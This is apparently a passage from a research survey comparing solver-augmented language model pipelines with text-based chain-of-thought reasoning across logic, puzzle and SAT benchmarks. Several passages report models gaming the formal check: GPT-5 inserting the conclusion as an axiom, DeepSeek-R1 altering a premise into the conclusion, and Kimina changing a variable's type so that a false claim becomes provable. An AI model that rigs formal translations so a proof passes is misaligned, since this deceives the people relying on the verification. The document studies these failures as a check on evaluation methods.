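The design of the test probably encouraged this, because the proof step couldn't send a bad translation back and its prompt showed only an example in which the proof succeeds. For 90 of GPT-5's 111 wrong answers on FOLIO, the correct answer was "uncertain", so a faithful translation would have left no proof to find. The result is stronger evidence against this way of separating translation from proof than against separating them in general.

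### A problem about Olympic medals

One FOLIO problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, which were the Tokyo games, and the correct label is "true". GPT-5 translated the premise and the conclusion as:

```
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics
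```

This follows the wording closely. But the premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, and to Lean the two predicates are unrelated. The proof needs a rule that connects them:

```
∀e ∀p ∀c (HeldIn(e, p) ∧ WonMostMedalsInLocation(c, p)
          → WonMostMedalsInEvent(c, e))
```

If GPT-5 had added this rule as an axiom, a reader could have judged it. The rule isn't strictly true, since Tokyo also hosted the 1964 games. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion itself as an axiom, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 still answered "uncertain", which counts as wrong.

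DeepSeek-R1 wrote:

```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

The premise and the conclusion are now the same formula. The model's trace had included the remark that reading the premise this way "would make the theorem trivial". The model answered "true", which counts as correct.

Scoring by accuracy therefore rewards the less faithful translation, which is also harder to catch. GPT-5's extra axiom shows up when its file is compared before and after the proof step, but DeepSeek-R1 changed nothing between the steps, and the judge missed the altered premise. Many human reviewers might miss it too, because most people would take "in Tokyo" to mean the games there. DeepSeek-R1's reading is reasonable, but it puts the connecting rule inside the translation, where it is hard to see.

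Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) explains that in mathematics the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms, and that any other name is a problem that a successful compilation wouldn't reveal. In a logic problem, every premise is an axiom, so someone has to compare the list with the problem's text. GPT-5's addition would stand out in the list, but DeepSeek-R1's altered premise would not.

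### Translators that correct the text

Some models also fix outright errors while translating. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and used a language model to make each one invalid. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of an invalid step is a false statement, so if a prover can prove the translation, the translator has changed the meaning.

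This happened often with the four models trained specifically to translate into Lean. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, had the highest rate on the three hardest of the four problem sets. The other four systems were general-purpose models (Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2), and their rates were much lower. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialized models learn to do this because their training aims at correct Lean proofs.

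One altered step assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and has 51 in place of the correct 45. Kimina, one of the specialized models, declared x to be a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is contradictory and any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, found a similar pattern with whole proofs. They changed numbers, swapped symbols and deleted the reasoning behind steps in correct proofs. For example, if a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they might change the 14 to 16 and check which number appeared in the Lean version. When the change was inside a proof, the seven models mostly restored the original content. This is partly unsurprising, because four of the seven are provers trained to find a proof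 of a given statement. Restoring a step helps to prove the theorem, but a system that uses Lean to find mistakes in someone's reasoning can then miss them.

### Reporting the verdict

After the solver finishes, a language model often reports the verdict to the user in words. Huang and Deng gave five open models verdicts that a separate check had confirmed. The models almost always reported them correctly when the input contained no misleading text. Untrusted text in the input can make the report contradict the verdict, but taking the answer directly from the verdict prevents this.

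That protection covers only the last step. In the medals problem, GPT-5's proof relied on an axiom that GPT-5 had added, and Lean accepted it, so a system that took its answer directly from Lean would have reported "true."

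## Solvers compared with models that reason in text

Early solver pipelines easily beat chain of thought, partly because the models of 2022 and 2023 reasoned poorly. Newer models are trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces, and adding a solver now raises their accuracy on the usual logic benchmarks by less than a percentage point on average. A solver still helps a great deal on problems that need a long search, provided the model can translate them into a formal language.

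### Strengths of each method

A model that reasons in text doesn't have to commit to a formalization. It can reread the question at any step, and it can use facts the text leaves out, such as that a dog in a field is outside. In the contract study, all five models scored higher than Z3 when they reasoned over their own formulas.

The same freedom lets a model assume things that the text doesn't support. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) describes a ProofWriter problem in which Bob is green and the text doesn't establish whether he is white. Claude Sonnet 4 assumed that a person has only one color and answered "false" instead of "unknown".

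The main argument for solvers is that the search grows much faster than the translation as problems get larger. A logic grid puzzle with N houses and M properties has (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is 4 for a 2×2 puzzle and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for a 6×6 puzzle. Ishay and Lee give an example of a 6×6 puzzle with 25 clues, for which the model's program has about one line per clue. A person can check those lines against the clues one by one. A long chain of thought is harder to check because it mixes interpreting the clues with making deductions from them.

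### SymbCoT and LoGiPT

Two early projects tried to keep the logic and drop the solver, on the grounds that a single syntax error could leave a solver with no answer.

*Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2024) presents SymbCoT, a method in which a language model translates the problem into formulas, plans a proof, carries it out using the rules of logic, and checks both the translation and the proof. The model does every step itself and keeps the original text beside the formulas throughout.

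One of their examples shows how formulas can help without a solver. One person in a six-way tie on a golf leaderboard was from Belgium, and Descampe is a Belgian on that leaderboard. Chain of thought led the model to conclude that Descampe was in the tie. The correct answer is "uncertain", which is easier to see from the formula because it represents the person in the tie only as some Belgian.

With GPT-4, SymbCoT beat both chain of thought and Logic-LM on all five of Logic-LM's benchmarks. Its lead over chain of thought ranged from 0.8 to 17.8 points, and its lead over Logic-LM was only 0.9 points on AR-LSAT. These advantages did not always hold with other models. With GPT-3.5, SymbCoT trailed Logic-LM on FOLIO, and in a later comparison by Ni and colleagues using GPT-4o, it scored 34.2% on AR-LSAT while plain chain of thought scored 36.1%. Dropping the solver also lowered accuracy where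 translation is easy. On ProofWriter with GPT-4, SymbCoT reached 82.5% and LINC reached 98.3%.

LoGiPT is a language model trained to imitate a solver (Feng, Xu and colleagues, *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, 2023). Small open models of the time were poor at translating problems into formulas. Vicuna-13B wrote executable formulas for only 17% of ProofWriter problems.

Feng and colleagues changed the source code of the Pyke solver so that it printed the rule it used at each step, the name it put in place of the variable, and the new fact that followed. GPT-4 translated the training problems, and the researchers discarded those that Pyke couldn't run. They then trained 13-billion-parameter models on Pyke's records of the rest, 41,433 of them from ProofWriter.

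The best version of LoGiPT scored 89.5% on ProofWriter, compared with 79.7% for Logic-LM with GPT-4. On PrOntoQA it scored 96.4%, slightly below GPT-4 with chain of thought at 98.8%. LoGiPT still translates each problem into predicates, facts and rules before it starts deducing, but it has no separate program to reject a malformed formula. Its training data also contained the same kinds of templated sentences as the tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary text.

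### Strong models on the standard benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compared chain of thought with solver pipelines for four strong models from 2025. Each method had one attempt, with no repair or voting, and the system guessed at random if the formulas didn't run. The table gives accuracy in percent. On PrOntoQA, every model scored 100% with both methods.

| Model | ProofWriter, text | ProofWriter, solver | LogicalDeduction, text | LogicalDeduction, solver |
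|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, the solver's effect ranged from −0.25 points for Claude to +0.63 for Gemini. With the solver, every model solved about 592 of 600 ProofWriter problems, which suggests that the remaining errors share a cause. The fixed program that converts the formulas for the solver is a more likely cause than the benchmark's labels, which are probably not responsible because GPT-5 scored 99.6% in text when its prompt included worked examples.

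Weaker models gave mixed results. Qwen3-32B gained 2 to 10 points from the solver, while Gemma 3 27B gained 8 on ProofWriter and lost 8 or 9 on the other two benchmarks. GPT-5 nano's score on ProofWriter fell from 98.8% to 45.0% with the solver. Random guesses are right a third of the time on that benchmark, so a system would score 45% if only about 18% of its formulas ran, all of those gave the right answer, and it guessed on the rest. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 models kept trying to solve the problems in prose when the prompt asked for formulas, so almost none of their output ran.

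The same narrowing appears on AR-LSAT, which has harder questions. The next table compares one chain of thought with ten paths of Draft-and-Prune, which discards programs that don't yield exactly one answer.

| Model | Chain of thought (%) | Draft-and-Prune (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.13 | 80.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.04 | 93.83 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.65 | 95.43 |

Draft-and-Prune, the solver method, removed almost two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's errors, but it had ten attempts and used the exam's guarantee that exactly one option is correct. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, Ni and colleagues also gave chain of thought several attempts and a majority vote. This improved chain of thought's results, but it still did worse than Draft-and-Prune.

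Kimi-K2.5 scored 220 out of 230 with chain of thought, which left it almost no room to improve. Ni and colleagues found that 9 of the test questions are faulty: eight have the wrong label and one belongs to a different puzzle. A system that answered every sound question correctly and missed those nine would score 221, or 96.1%.

A tie near such a ceiling shows that both methods can solve questions of this difficulty, but not that they are equally good, because the few questions that could separate them are mostly faulty. It also doesn't predict results on larger problems, since the exam's puzzles are meant for people to solve by hand in minutes. And the questions have been public for years, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

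### Problems with altered nouns

Text reasoning can also depend on familiar wording. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested this on 81 FOLIO problems and on versions that replace the main nouns with implausible ones but leave the logic unchanged. In the badge problem, for example, every teapot that attended the talk might get a badge.

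The new nouns make no difference to Prover9, so they can affect LINC only through the translation. The table gives accuracy in percent for five open models. Both methods use a majority vote over ten samples.

| Model | Chain of thought, original → altered | LINC, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
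| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

LINC's accuracy changed by at most five points, while chain of thought lost 26 points with Mistral and 20 with Llama. But chain of thought was still more accurate than LINC on the altered problems with all five models, and its accuracy barely changed with three of them. Some of LINC's stability may also come from its low accuracy, since a formula with a syntax error will usually fail with either noun.

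To improve LINC, Bansal and colleagues added written reasoning between each sentence and its formula in the prompt's examples. On the 204 problems of FOLIO's validation set, this raised accuracy by 1 to 10 points but left it 2 to 14 points below chain of thought. All five models tested have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models, which translate better and may also depend less on familiar nouns.

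### Longer deductions

The gap between the methods reappears on larger problems. Wang and colleagues generated deduction problems that need up to 17 steps, and the table gives accuracy on them in percent.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

The curves separate after about five steps. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems need at most five, which helps explain why the strong models tie on them.

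The solver method also becomes less accurate as proofs get longer. Proof length has little effect on the prover itself, but longer problems have more sentences to translate, and one lost premise can break the proof. Both the solver method and chain of thought err mostly by failing to find proofs that exist. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver method got 98% of the "uncertain" conclusions right, but only 58% of the true ones and 56% of the false ones. Chain of thought got 94%, 43% and 29%.

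These problems may favor solvers, because the researchers generated them from formulas before turning them into English. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the measured advantage as an upper bound. However, they also discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. This probably removed some of the problems hardest for text reasoning, which would make the solvers' advantage look smaller.

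### Larger grid puzzles

In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) compared text reasoning with several pipelines on ZebraLogic and on 400 larger puzzles of their own. In their system, the model translates each clue into a call to one of a fixed set of functions. An exact-cover solver, which looks for a set of options that covers every item exactly once, then fills in the grid. If the solver finds no solution or more than one, the model can revise its calls.

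The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, two open models.

| Possible arrangements | Qwen3, text | Qwen3, Logic-LM | Qwen3, exact cover | gpt-oss, text | gpt-oss, exact cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 10³ | 99.4 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 90.9 | 99.7 |
| 10³–10⁶ | 95.7 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 61.1 | 98.6 |
| 10⁶–10¹⁰ | 55.0 | 74.5 | 92.5 | 13.5 | 92.5 |
| 10¹⁰–10¹⁸ | 6.5 | 66.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 33.5 |
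| 10¹⁸–10³⁰ | 0.8 | 11.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 94.2 |
| 10³⁰–10⁵⁰ | 0.0 | 2.0 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 70.6 |

With Qwen3, reasoning in text did slightly better than exact cover on the smallest puzzles and worse from the second size on. It stayed ahead of Logic-LM until the third size. A pipeline that translates less reliably therefore needs larger puzzles to outperform reasoning in text.

The cap on output length makes these crossing points appear too early. The cap was 4,096 tokens per call on the first four sizes and 30,720 on the last two. The last column shows the effect: gpt-oss with exact cover solved 33.5% of puzzles at the fourth size but 94.2% at the harder fifth size. According to the paper's appendix, the lower cap didn't apply to the solver pipelines, but this jump suggests that it did. Text reasoning needs many more tokens than translation, so the cap probably hurt it more. Even with the higher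 cap, though, gpt-oss reasoning in text used all 30,720 tokens on every puzzle at the two largest sizes without giving an answer.

Ishay and Lee tested larger models and found the crossing point at a larger puzzle size. They used 100 of ZebraLogic's largest puzzles, the fourth size in the table above, and 100 new ones in five sizes from 4×4 to 12×12. In their solver method, the model writes answer set programs for Clingo.

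| Model | ZebraLogic, text | ZebraLogic, solver | 4×4 to 12×12, text | 4×4 to 12×12, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7 | 96.7 | 32.3 | 97.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.7 | 95.0 | 34.0 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0 | 97.3 | 27.7 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 7.0 | 37.0 |

The three reasoning models (the first three rows) solved 75% to 89% of ZebraLogic's largest puzzles in text, compared with 6.5% for Qwen3. They solved about a third of the new puzzles in text. A model that solved all the 4×4 puzzles, 60% of the 6×6 ones and nothing larger would score 32%, so text reasoning probably began to fail between 6×6 and 8×8.

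Token use followed the same pattern. When the models reasoned in text, it peaked at 8×8 and then fell, as if they had stopped attempting full solutions. When they used the solver, it rose steadily with puzzle size. At 12×12, which allows about 10¹⁰⁴ arrangements, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 25,000 tokens per puzzle with either method, but it solved all of the puzzles with Clingo and none in text.

### Satisfiability and Sudoku

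Some tests avoid translation by giving the model a formula. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, asked 12 models whether all the clauses in a list could be true at once. In 3-SAT, each clause has three alternatives, such as "a or not-b or c", and no known method is fast in every case. 2-SAT has two alternatives per clause and can always be solved quickly.

Ordinary accuracy was misleading because many models called almost every formula satisfiable and scored well on sets where most formulas were. Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right on half of these formulas but gets no credit.

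The models did poorly on 3-SAT formulas with more than about 25 variables, but GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model stayed accurate on 2-SAT formulas beyond 50 variables. This suggests that the difficulty of the search limits the models more than the length of the formula does. MiniSat, an ordinary SAT solver, solved every formula in the study.

The size of the puzzles that models can solve in text is rising quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports tests on hard puzzles without a solver. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles they were given from each benchmark. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of a set of hard puzzles in Snowflake, a Sudoku variant, each in under a minute. The April Snowflake puzzles came from an earlier generator, so the two rounds are not directly comparable.

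Models still had trouble in October with Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard standard Sudokus. Of 50 puzzles, Opus 5.5 ran out of output tokens on 14. GPT-6 Astra stopped with a provider error on 6 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 11, after up to 52 minutes, which may reflect the service's limits more than the models' reasoning. A standard Sudoku is an ideal case for a solver, because its rules are always the same (no repeated digit in any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes) and the model only has to copy the given digits.

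The evidence on scheduling is less direct. The CP-SynC-XL tests include scheduling problems, but they compare kinds of program with one another and not with reasoning in text.

### Letting the model decide

Most of these experiments fix the method in advance. An agent (a model that works in a loop and can use tools) could instead solve small problems in text and send large ones to a solver.

In Ishay and Lee's system, the model always writes a program, then sees Clingo's output and chooses whether to accept the answer or revise the program, up to ten times. In one of their examples, the first program required each piece of clothing to be in exactly one house but allowed several in the same house. Clingo raised no error and returned a solution in which one person wore a watch, a T-shirt and a coat. A model that compares this answer with the puzzle can notice the problem.

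Most of the gain over text reasoning came from revising the programs. Averaged over five models and seven test sets, text reasoning scored 51.3%, a single program without revision 54.6%, and programs with revision 78.0%. But a model's approval of its own answers is only a moderately reliable check. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 989 of 1,000 answers, and 50 of those were wrong, so it accepted most of its remaining mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 approved 667, and 249 of those were wrong.

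Other systems divide control between the language model and the solver differently. In CP-Agent (Skaisgiris et al., 2025), a coding agent writes, runs and revises constraint programs in a persistent Python session. In SymBa (Wang et al., 2025), the solver directs the proof and calls the language model only when a premise is missing.

In Ishay and Lee's tests, a model that could choose the better method for each problem would have done better than one that always used the solver or always reasoned in text. With the solver, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 15.0% to 67.0% on Sudoku variants but fell from 81.0% to 72.7% on block-stacking problems with disguised names. Its accuracy also fell slightly, from 88.2% to 85.2%, on BoardgameQA, where the text states which rule takes priority when two conflict. To choose well, a model would have to estimate how much search a problem needs and how reliably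 it can translate the problem. Using the solver may also save less work than expected, because reasoning models often solve a problem in their traces before they write the program.
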